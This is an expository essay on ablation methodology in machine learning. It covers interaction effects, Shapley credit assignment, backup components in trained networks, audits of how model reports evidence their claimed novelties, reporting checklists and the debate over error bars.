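A harder task in the same benchmark includes six of the eight possible combinations of three components. The missing two are B alone and B with C, so the results don't show how well B works without A. The mock paper calls A the most critical component. The full system scores 0.981, and removing only B lowers that to 0.856. If B with C scored above 0.856, removing A would lower the score less than removing B does, and the paper's ranking would be wrong.

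### Splitting a joint loss with Shapley values

Shapley values deal with order dependence by averaging over every order of removal. Five components can be removed in 120 orders. A component's Shapley value is the drop in performance when it is removed, averaged over all 120 orders, and the five values add up to the difference in performance between the intact system and the system with all five removed.

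The calculation is easy to follow for D and E alone, with A, B and C always in place:

| Order of removal (invented data) | Loss when D goes | Loss when E goes |
|---|---|---|
| D first, then E | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| E first, then D | 9.6 | −0.6 |
| Average | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The Shapley shares add up to the joint effect of 9.0 points. They are useful for dividing credit, but they don't predict the effect of deleting one component. D's share of 5.2 exceeds the 3-point threshold, although deleting D alone lowers the score by 0.8 points. Two independent components with single effects of 5.2 and 3.8 would get the same shares. Authors who report Shapley values should therefore publish the scores used to compute them, and should not compare the values with a threshold meant for single removals.

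*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses this method to divide credit among the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of language-model agents. It found that reflection, in which an agent evaluates its own work, contributed little. The method suits agents because they often have only a few modules and need no retraining.

### A full factorial study of an agent

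In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent modules. Each version used the language model Llama-3.1-8B to answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The score, from 0 to 100, measures word overlap with the right answer. The agent with all five modules scored 21.0, and the agent with none scored 4.7.

| Module | Gain when added to the bare agent | Loss when removed from the full agent | Shapley value |
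|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 23.7 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| Structured reasoning | 5.2 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Reflection | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Memory | 2.8 | −4.4 | −1.6 |
| Planning | −3.7 | −0.3 | −2.9 |

Tool use ranks first in every column, but part of its effect may come from agents that could not submit answers properly without it, since its module also contains the submission command. The effects of the weaker modules vary by column. Memory helps the bare agent but hurts the full one, and planning is the most harmful module by Shapley value but almost harmless by leave-one-out.

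The leave-one-out column also does not show the best agent. The highest score after a single removal was 25.4, while the agent with only tool use scored 28.4. When Liu repeated the main versions with ten seeds, the agent with only tool use still beat the full agent, by 23.3 to 17.7.

One pair in Liu's scores looks just like D and E. Removing memory from the full agent raised the score by 4.4 points and removing reflection changed nothing, but removing both lowered it by 6.3. The interaction is 10.7 points, the largest of the ten pairs. Liu also ran the full agent and these three ablated versions with ten seeds. In those averages, removing memory lowered the score by 0.7 points, while removing either reflection alone or both components raised it by 0.4. The interaction is then −0.7 points, so the apparent backup was probably noise.

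An interaction combines four scores and an effect combines two, so measuring an interaction with the same precision would take twice as many questions if the scores had equal and independent errors. Picking the largest of ten interactions biases the estimate upward, just as picking the largest of many effects does.

Liu concludes that the modules contribute mostly independently, because a model with no interactions explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores. This is weak evidence about most of the modules, because the presence or absence of tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variance.

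Liu also points to cases where a module's effect changes sign. Structured reasoning lowered the score by about 7 points when added to tool use alone, but raised it by 9 when planning and reflection were also present. None of the largest reversals is individually significant after correction. Liu also claims that adding modules one at a time would stop at tool use on the mathematics test GSM8K, but this conflicts with the published scores. Adding reflection to tool use raises accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%, the best result of all.

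### Compensation inside trained networks

Language models can compensate for a removed part without being designed to. *The Hydra Effect* described this in a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's preferred next word, then ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than this direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution after the ablation, and some later MLP layers that normally lower the preferred word's score lowered it less.

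The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. The researchers noted that they would need to ablate several layers together to learn whether the later layer also replaced the information the ablated layer supplied.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used joint ablation to find backups for particular attention heads. They studied the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where three heads are largely responsible for producing the right name. The model's score for the right name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing all three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing the three together with those eight did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

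Gong and colleagues test every other head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In the invented study, E's effect is −0.6 points with D present and 8.2 with D removed, so it grows by 8.8 points, the same as the interaction. Gong and colleagues use the same logic but measure the change in all the model's predictions rather than in accuracy.

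They also proved that no score based only on each component's behaviour in the intact model can always find a backup. A backup that stays inactive until the main component fails can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a useless component. On GPT-2 small, their method ranked the known backups above other heads with a ROC AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The method depends on removing the right main components first. When they started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance.

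#### Spare parts or counterweights

Researchers disagree about what these backup components do before the ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that they are already active and oppose the main component's effect. Removing the main component then weakens this opposition, which looks like a repair.

To test this, they changed a main component's signal gradually instead of deleting it. The contribution of a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then jump, while a counterweight's should change in proportion to the signal. In four models judging whether statements were true or false, 68 of 81 downstream components had a reliable linear response. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the main signal on. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded this way,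 and all seven were counterweights.

The straight line holds only within the range of signals that the models normally produce, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 parts for their connection to words about truth. Their result therefore doesn't rule out inactive backups elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tested Pythia-410M by removing, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve earlier information. The backup heads contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so.

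Under both explanations, removing one component at a time can understate a component's importance. In an ablation table, a backup that is an inactive spare has an effect of zero, while one that acts as a counterweight can have a negative effect, because removing it from the intact system improves performance. A small negative effect is therefore a reason to include a component in a joint removal, although noise can also produce one.

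### Six blocks that matter together

Kousar and Zia found a much larger gap between single and joint effects in the image classifier MambaVision-T. Removing its six attention blocks one at a time lowers the score by 0.23 to 1.13 points each, and these drops add up to 2.96 points. Removing all six together lowers it by 20.58 points, about seven times that sum.

Removing six blocks also disturbs the network more than removing one, so they compared the result with size-matched controls for the whole group. In the independent control, they shuffled each block's disturbance in its own random order. But the real disturbances add up because they partly point in the same direction, and separate shuffles destroy this alignment. The aligned control therefore used one shuffled order for all the blocks in a stage of the network.

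| Intervention on MambaVision-T | Loss (points) | Loss relative to the sum of single losses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove six attention blocks | 20.58 | 7.0 times |
| Aligned control | 7.81 | 2.5 times |
| Independent control | 4.22 | 1.4 times |
| Remove six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 3.7 times |
| Aligned control | 1.80 | 1.6 times |
| Independent control | 1.27 | 1.1 times |

Alignment explains part of the extra damage, but actually removing the attention blocks still does 12.77 points more damage than the aligned control. The two larger MambaVision models showed the same pattern. Removing the blocks one at a time had suggested that their specific computations hardly mattered, but removing them as a group shows that together they matter a great deal. The comparison between block types is still confounded with position.

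Kousar and Zia also removed each of the 66 pairs of blocks in turn. Nine pairs had a significant interaction after Holm's correction, and in each case the joint loss was larger than the sum of the two individual losses. In all nine pairs the blocks were of the same type, and in seven they were direct neighbours. Two pairs of neighbouring blocks of different types had no significant interaction, which suggests that being neighbours isn't enough to produce one.

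Aligned controls reproduced most of the extra damage for the four attention pairs with the strongest interactions. Only the pair L2B4 and L2B5 clearly exceeded its control, by 0.84 points. L2B4 ranked first in the single ablations, but removing it did no more damage than its own control.

Testing every pair would still have missed much of the group's importance. The interaction for the whole attention group is 20.58 − 2.96 = 17.6 points. The four strongest attention pairs have interactions between 0.49 and 2.16 points. Even if three of the 15 attention pairs reached 2.16 and the other twelve reached 0.49, the total would be only 12.4 points. Interactions among three or more blocks must therefore account for at least 5 points.

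### What to claim, and what to remove first

Leave-one-out results support claims about one component with all the others in place. Component A's effect of 12.0 points is still a valid measurement of that, whatever the interactions are. But the results don't show that two components with small effects can both go, that a component is useless in a different system, or that the effects divide up the total gain. If the invented study had stopped at single removals, it could have reported:

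> With the other four components in place, removing A lowered the score by 12.0 points, and we found no clear loss from removing D or E. We did not remove components together, so these results do not show that D and E can both be deleted.

Testing one extra version, with all five components removed, can show how much the single effects leave out. Suppose the score falls to the 25.0% floor, a loss of 55.0 points. The five single effects add up to only 21.2 points, so the other 33.8 depend on combinations. Even if the two totals had matched, positive and negative interactions might have cancelled out.

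On a small budget, the first joint removal should include every component that the authors intend to call unimportant. In the invented study, those are D and E, and removing them together takes one version and reveals the 9.0-point loss. If removing a larger group causes a loss, the authors can split the group in half and test the removal of each half.

The next candidates for joint removal are components that could do the same job, such as neighbouring layers of the same type, or a search tool and a memory that hold the same facts. If more runs are possible, authors can remove the component with the largest effect and then also remove each of the others in turn, as Gong and colleagues did with their main heads. In the invented study, this takes four more versions and would find any backups for A. It would not find the link between D and E, because no version removes both.

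These steps bring the invented study to 11 versions (the original six, one without D and E, and four more without A). Testing all pairs would take 16, and the full factorial would take 32. In a trained network, each group also needs control removals of the same size. A retraining study may have the resources for only one joint removal, that of D and E.

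## How often these items are missing, and why

The most recent evidence comes from developers' technical reports on open-weight language models, whose trained weights anyone can download. In November 2026, Bahaeddin Türkoğlu's *The novelty exposed* counted how often developers test the parts they present as new.

### Counts from three audits

Türkoğlu started from 171 language-model architectures in a software library run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The library's documentation links to no preprint for 80 of them and to 82 different papers for the other 91. Of these papers, 64 named the model, dated from 2020 or later and covered more than a single component. Türkoğlu drew 40 of the 64 at random, sampling each period separately. The sample excludes the 80 architectures without a paper, which are the least well documented, so it probably makes the field's reporting look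 better than it is.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each report separately. They listed every architectural or training choice that the developers presented as new in the abstract, introduction or list of contributions, and classified the evidence for it. They had to support each answer with a quotation, and a script checked that the quotation was in the report. Both models listed the same 51 choices, and they agreed on the evidence for 78% of them (kappa = 0.67). Another 53 choices were on only one model's list. A third model, Grok 4.7, ruled on those and on the disagreements. No human had checked the models' answers when the study came out.

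The final list has 73 claims from 28 reports. The other 12 reports make no such claim.

| Evidence for the claimed novelty | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with and without it, at equal model size, data and training length | 19 | 26% |
| Comparison that changed other things as well | 20 | 27% |
| No comparison | 34 | 47% |

Eleven of the 28 reports have a controlled comparison for at least one claim, and four have one for every claim.

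The 73 claims aren't independent. Nine come from LongCat-Flash's report, none with a controlled comparison. Grouping the claims by report, the 95% interval for the share with a controlled comparison (26%) is about 11% to 41% for reports of this kind. The interval doesn't account for coding errors, and the third model settled 7 of the 19 controlled cases.

Evidence of repeated training is much rarer. Only four of the 40 reports, BigBird, ELECTRA, X-MOD and Falcon, give more than one training run or a spread across runs. Türkoğlu codes the other 36 as not reporting the number of runs. All four date from 2023 or earlier, though the sample includes 26 later reports.

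Untested claims about new parts matter because most of those parts may not help. Türkoğlu cites a 2021 study by Narang and colleagues, who tried many proposed changes to the transformer (the architecture behind most language models) in one shared codebase. Most of the changes didn't improve performance there. A 2026 follow-up found the same in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

For studies of trained networks, the closest thing to a count is a May 2026 audit, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten papers on the inner workings of neural networks stated the assumptions that connect a measurement to a causal claim. For example, concluding that a component does nothing because ablating it has no effect assumes that no other component took over. None of the ten papers had a section on such assumptions.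 Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five papers treated a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as causal support without separating the two.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They also didn't record baselines, rankings, thresholds or error bars. They later extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions, but the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found one.

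*NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018), an older audit that did count error bars, reviewed 121 papers from NeurIPS 2017 that proposed methods for predicting labels or values from tabular data. Confidence intervals appeared in 32% of the papers, but none of those papers explained the calculation. Only 3% formally compared methods, for example with a significance test, and 91% lacked a floor, which is the score for guessing or another uninformed method. The reviewers checked only whether each item was present, so some of the intervals they counted may have been wrong.

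These figures predate the NeurIPS checklist, which began in 2021. Without a comparable count of recent papers, it is hard to tell whether the checklist has helped. None of the three audits recorded whether researchers sorted their effects or stated a critical threshold, so it is unknown how often papers omit these items.

### What published rules require

NeurIPS requires every author to complete the checklist (*Main Track Handbook*, 2026). The current error-bar item, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), calls for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind the main claims. Authors also have to make clear whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error.

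The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a computational linguistics conference, was more specific about repeated runs. It required authors who ran several experiments, for example to search for good settings, to report the exact number of training and evaluation runs and a summary statistic such as the variance. Of the three sets of rules, only Türkoğlu's proposed rules for model reports mention ablations.

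| Item | NeurIPS 2026 | NAACL 2021 | Türkoğlu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of each new part | No | No | Yes, or a statement that developers ran none |
| Reference scores from one common setup | No specific rule | No specific rule | Yes, with any copied scores marked |
| Effects in order of size | No | No | No |
| Critical threshold | No | No | No |
| Uncertainty | Error bars or tests, with the method explained | Number of runs and a summary of their spread | More than one run, or a statement that there was only one |

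Two other standards cover some of the missing items. REFORMS, a checklist for research that uses machine learning, includes uncertainty estimates and the choice of comparison models. STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, includes ablation results or a statement about them. Neither includes ranked components or a critical threshold.

All five general checklists omit ranking and thresholds, perhaps because they have to suit every kind of paper and many experiments have no components to rank. Lin and Liu would add a rule for interpretability papers that make causal claims, requiring researchers to number their assumptions and, for each core one, test it, show how the conclusion changes if it fails, or describe a finding that would count against it.

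### Computing cost and the reasons authors give

NeurIPS lets authors answer "no" to the error-bar question if they explain why. Recent papers give these explanations:

- *Know What You Need* (2026): "Results are based on single training runs due to computational cost."
- *Cost-Aware Contrastive Routing for LLMs* (2025): "We could not provide error bars deviation due to computational costs."
- *Bidirectional Representations Augmented Autoregressive Biological Sequence Generation* (2025): each main experiment ran a single time "due to cost consideration".
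- *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025): the evaluation "takes hours on a GPU".
- *MARBLE* (2025): repeated runs of commercial models are "prohibitively expensive", and "large performance gaps" support the main conclusions.
- *HIST3R* (2026): the evaluation "follows prior streaming reconstruction work and reports deterministic benchmark metrics".

These papers aren't a random sample, so they show which reasons authors give but not how common each reason is. Authors may also leave out some of their reasons. A copy of the NeurIPS *paper information checklist* offers the model answer "error bars are not reported because it would be too computationally expensive", and anyone who adapts that sentence has met the requirement without needing to mention other motives.

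In some studies, repeating the experiment with more seeds would clearly take a lot of compute. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) compared four ways of representing images and needed four large trained models for each, so every additional seed would have meant 16 more training runs. For a language model trained from scratch, a second run doubles the training compute.

Cost explains much less about the other omissions. Stating that a result comes from one run takes a sentence, yet 36 of Türkoğlu's 40 reports don't give the number of runs. Two thirds of the papers that Király and colleagues reviewed had no confidence intervals, although their methods were probably far cheaper to train than a modern language model. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) used three seeds and reports the average and best result for each method, but it gives no error bars, although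 the spread could have been calculated from the same three scores.

The last two reasons in the list also leave out an option that requires no new runs. Researchers can calculate an interval over the test scenes even when a metric is deterministic. *MARBLE* could likewise calculate an interval over its test tasks from results it already has. A large gap may well be convincing, as component A's 12.0 points are in the invented study, but it takes an interval to show that the gap is large compared with the noise.

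*WovenAnchor Matcher* (2026), which presents a method for matching points between images, reports the spread across seven training runs of the main model. The researchers generally trained each ablated version only once, but readers can still get a rough error bar. If the ablated versions vary as much between runs as the main model does, the difference between one ablated run and the average of the seven main-model runs has a standard error of √(1 + 1/7), or about 1.07, times the standard deviation of those seven runs.

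### Page limits, reviewers and the clean story

NeurIPS limits the main text of a submission to nine pages, including figures and tables, which puts pressure on large ablation tables. Appendices don't count towards the limit and can be any length, but NeurIPS's 2026 formatting instructions rule them out for critical experiments that support the main claims, and the handbook doesn't require reviewers to read supplementary material. So page limits can explain why an ablation is hard to find, but not why it is missing. In Türkoğlu's sample, nearly half the claims have no comparison, even though all 40 reports are preprints, which conference page limits don't constrain. Page limits don't explain missing intervals either, since an interval fits in the same row as the effect.

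*AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well language models plan ablations, reports that nearly half of all submissions to the ICLR machine learning conference from 2023 to 2025 had at least one review that mentioned ablations, though some of those mentions may be praise rather than requests. Reviewers have less reason to check whether an existing ablation table is complete. Under NeurIPS's 2026 reviewing guidelines, they assess whether the claims are well supported and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses, but the guidelines mention neither ablations nor error bars.

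The handbook also reminds reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection. There is a good argument for this leniency, since punishing a "no" would encourage authors to give a false "yes", but it also lets authors leave out error bars with little penalty if they say so. Peer review can't explain the gaps in Türkoğlu's reports, because developers usually release such reports before any outside review.

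Researchers may also omit ablations because the results could weaken the paper. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticised papers that report a gain without identifying its source. They noted that several changes can look like more work than one, even if only one helped and the researchers ran no ablations to show it. Türkoğlu makes a similar conjecture about model reports. A named change gives developers something to announce, while a controlled test uses computing that could go into the released model. A claim also looks weaker when developers admit they haven't tested it than when they say nothing.

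Researchers can also make their results look cleaner by choosing which runs to report. Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, warn that researchers who score their own models can retrain until they get a good test result, then report only that one. In an ablation study, they could also report an unlucky run of an ablated version, which would make the removed component look more important. Wyder and colleagues propose hidden test sets with an independent referee. This would make selection harder, but a referee who sees only the submitted predictions can't tell how many runs came before them.

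None of this evidence measures motives. A direct test of the explanation would have to compare published tables with complete experiment logs to see whether researchers omit small or negative effects more often than large ones.

### Recht's case against the statistical checklist

Some researchers leave out error bars because they think the field doesn't need them. The computer scientist Ben Recht made the case in July 2025. The 2021 checklist had one line on error bars, and NeurIPS added statistical significance in 2023 and a long paragraph of instructions in 2024. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, put the whole checklist at 3,800 words, twice its original length. He called statistics "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval" and gave several arguments:

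- Nobody has shown that the statistical guidelines improve the papers.
- Error bars add little on a small benchmark. If a test has 15 questions, researchers can read the answers, and a machine that solves even one hard problem is interesting.
- The field's main advances came from ideas that felt right to their inventors, without a statistical justification.
- NeurIPS asks authors to disclose the assumptions behind their error bars but doesn't require them to release their code. Recht blames the influence of companies that want to keep it private.

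Recht thought the original 2021 question was reasonable and didn't object to repeating experiments, because it is useful to know whether a result is stable or varies wildly from run to run.

Jessica Hullman, another computer scientist, responded a week later on a statistics blog. In *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), she asked why some researchers dismissed better reporting of uncertainty. In the comments, she agreed that significance tests aren't the answer and that extra statistics can give a false appearance of rigour. But she pointed out that papers often recommend a new method in general based on a few comparisons. She argued that critics who reject the checklist should suggest another way to keep claims in line with evidence.

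Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, proposed requiring open code, data and models so that readers could try a method and decide for themselves. He added that systematic errors, such as unfair comparisons, matter more than sampling errors, and that mandatory significance tests would slow the field down.

The statistician Andrew Gelman partly agreed with each. In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, Gelman (2025) called the checklist a bureaucratic nightmare and its advice on error bars bad. But he didn't accept that a bad checklist discredits statistics, which he expects to remain useful for language models. He also prefers not to require even the practices he values, such as registering a study plan in advance. Hullman complained in a comment on Gelman's post that Recht had treated her as a supporter of the NeurIPS checklist, which she wasn't.

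Recht is right about systematic errors, which are common in ablation studies. For example, error bars would not reveal that a baseline was measured with a better prompt. He is also right that the evidence for the checklist is thin, since the audits above don't compare papers from before and after its introduction.

Recht's argument about small benchmarks works less well for ablations. One solved problem can show that a system is capable of something, but an ablation effect is a difference between two versions of the system. If removing a component turns two of 15 answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the effect is 13 points, yet two changed answers would go the same way half the time by chance. Reading the two answers may suggest why they changed, but not whether the component would help on other questions. Recht's objection to normal approximations on such small tests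 is sound, but Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives that are easy to use.

Trying the code is a good way to test whether a whole method works but a poor way to learn why, because a user who adopts all five components and gets a good result has no reason to look for the two that do nothing. Open code would let that user run the ablations, but in a retraining study every sceptical reader would have to repeat the training. Publishing each version's answer to each test question would help more readers and require less computation. The files are small, and anyone could use them to calculate the paired intervals.

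### What needs more training and what is almost free

Suppose the invented study retrained the system once for each of its six versions. The missing items would then have very different costs:

| Missing item (invented study) | Extra training runs |
|---|---|
| The 80.0% baseline in the ablation table | 0 |
| Effects sorted by size | 0 |
| Paired intervals over the 500 questions | 0 |
| A statement that each version had one training run | 0 |
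| A critical threshold | 0 |
| Four more seeds for the intact system and the version without B | 8 |
| Four more seeds for all six versions | 24 |

Researchers need the answers to individual questions to compute the paired intervals. If they saved only the totals, they have to rerun the test on the trained versions. The threshold takes no computing, but they have to choose it before seeing the effects, so a reviewer can't usefully ask for one afterwards.

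If the study switches off parts of a trained network, almost all of these items take little compute, including control ablations. Agent studies cost more because each new attempt at a task means paying for more model calls, but an interval over the tasks already completed needs no new calls.

When researchers can do extra training for only one component, it makes sense to choose the one that the paper's main claim depends on. *Gaze World Model* (2026), which studies where people in images and videos are looking, did this for one of its loss terms. Its ablations compared versions that had each been trained once, so the researchers retrained the reference model and the version without that loss term, using three seeds for each.

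| Measure | Advantage of keeping the loss term | *p*-value | *p*-value after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location error, first dataset | 0.009 lower | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Location error, second dataset | 0.012 lower | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Average precision, four classes | 1.9 points higher | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| F1 score, four classes | 1.1 points higher | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The paper gives uncorrected *p*-values. After correction for the four measures, six training runs were enough to give fairly good evidence that the loss term improves location, but the evidence that it improves classification is inconclusive.

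Repeating only the intact system with several seeds takes even less compute, and it can show that a whole ablation table is too noisy to interpret. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts image models to new object-detection tasks from a few examples, and every figure in its ablation tables comes from a single run. The researchers trained the main configuration with three seeds on each dataset. Averaged over eight datasets, the standard deviation between seeds was 28% of the score. On one dataset the three scores were 6.81, 11.59 and 14.97.

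They advise readers to treat differences of less than about 1 point on a single dataset as ties. Their own data suggest a stricter rule. If the ablated versions vary as much as the intact one and the runs are independent, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run. That is 1.3 points on an airport dataset with relatively stable scores and 5.8 points on the dataset with the widest spread, so a 2-point effect could easily be noise on either. The disclosure is still valuable, because readers couldn't work this out without it.

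### Software that looks for missing ablations

Software could help with planning ablations, running them and checking the write-up, and each task needs its own test. *AblationBench* tests the planning. In one of its two parts, a language model proposes ablations for a paper, and its proposals are compared with the ablations the researchers ran. This part contains 230 ablations, about four per paper, of which 41% remove a component and 59% modify one. In the other part, the model suggests ablations that reviewers found missing, about two per paper.

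The best system tested in 2025 found 38% of the original ablations. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably score higher. The score is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a proposal that doesn't match the researchers' list can still be good. There are often several sensible ways to modify a component, and the list may have gaps. Even a perfect plan doesn't guarantee a usable report, as AblateCell's component table showed.

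*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a 2024 NeurIPS trial in which a language model compared authors' checklist answers with their papers. In one example, the model flagged that a paper didn't explain how the researchers had calculated their error bars. The same feedback slightly misstated the NeurIPS guidelines as preferring 95% confidence intervals or a stated number of standard deviations. The guidelines accept bars of one standard deviation if the authors label them, and prefer bars of two to a claimed 96% interval when the errors may not be normally distributed.

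Türkoğlu's study gives a rough idea of how reliable newer models are as checkers by measuring how often two of them agree, though both could be wrong. The models agreed on 95% of reports about whether there was more than one training run, with a kappa of 0.78. They agreed less often about whether a comparison was properly controlled, which makes sense because finding a stated number of runs is easier than judging whether anything else changed between two versions.

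An ablation that researchers ran but left out is harder to catch, because the paper may contain no trace of it. The benchmark for research agents by Wang, Lv and colleagues, which also contains the mock module table, includes a task of this kind, in which the agent has to spot configurations that are selectively missing from 150 logs. Outside a benchmark, this check works only if researchers share complete logs.

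A short script can find some gaps without logs or a language model by comparing the components named in the methods section with the rows of the table. It would have flagged the components missing from AblateCell's table.
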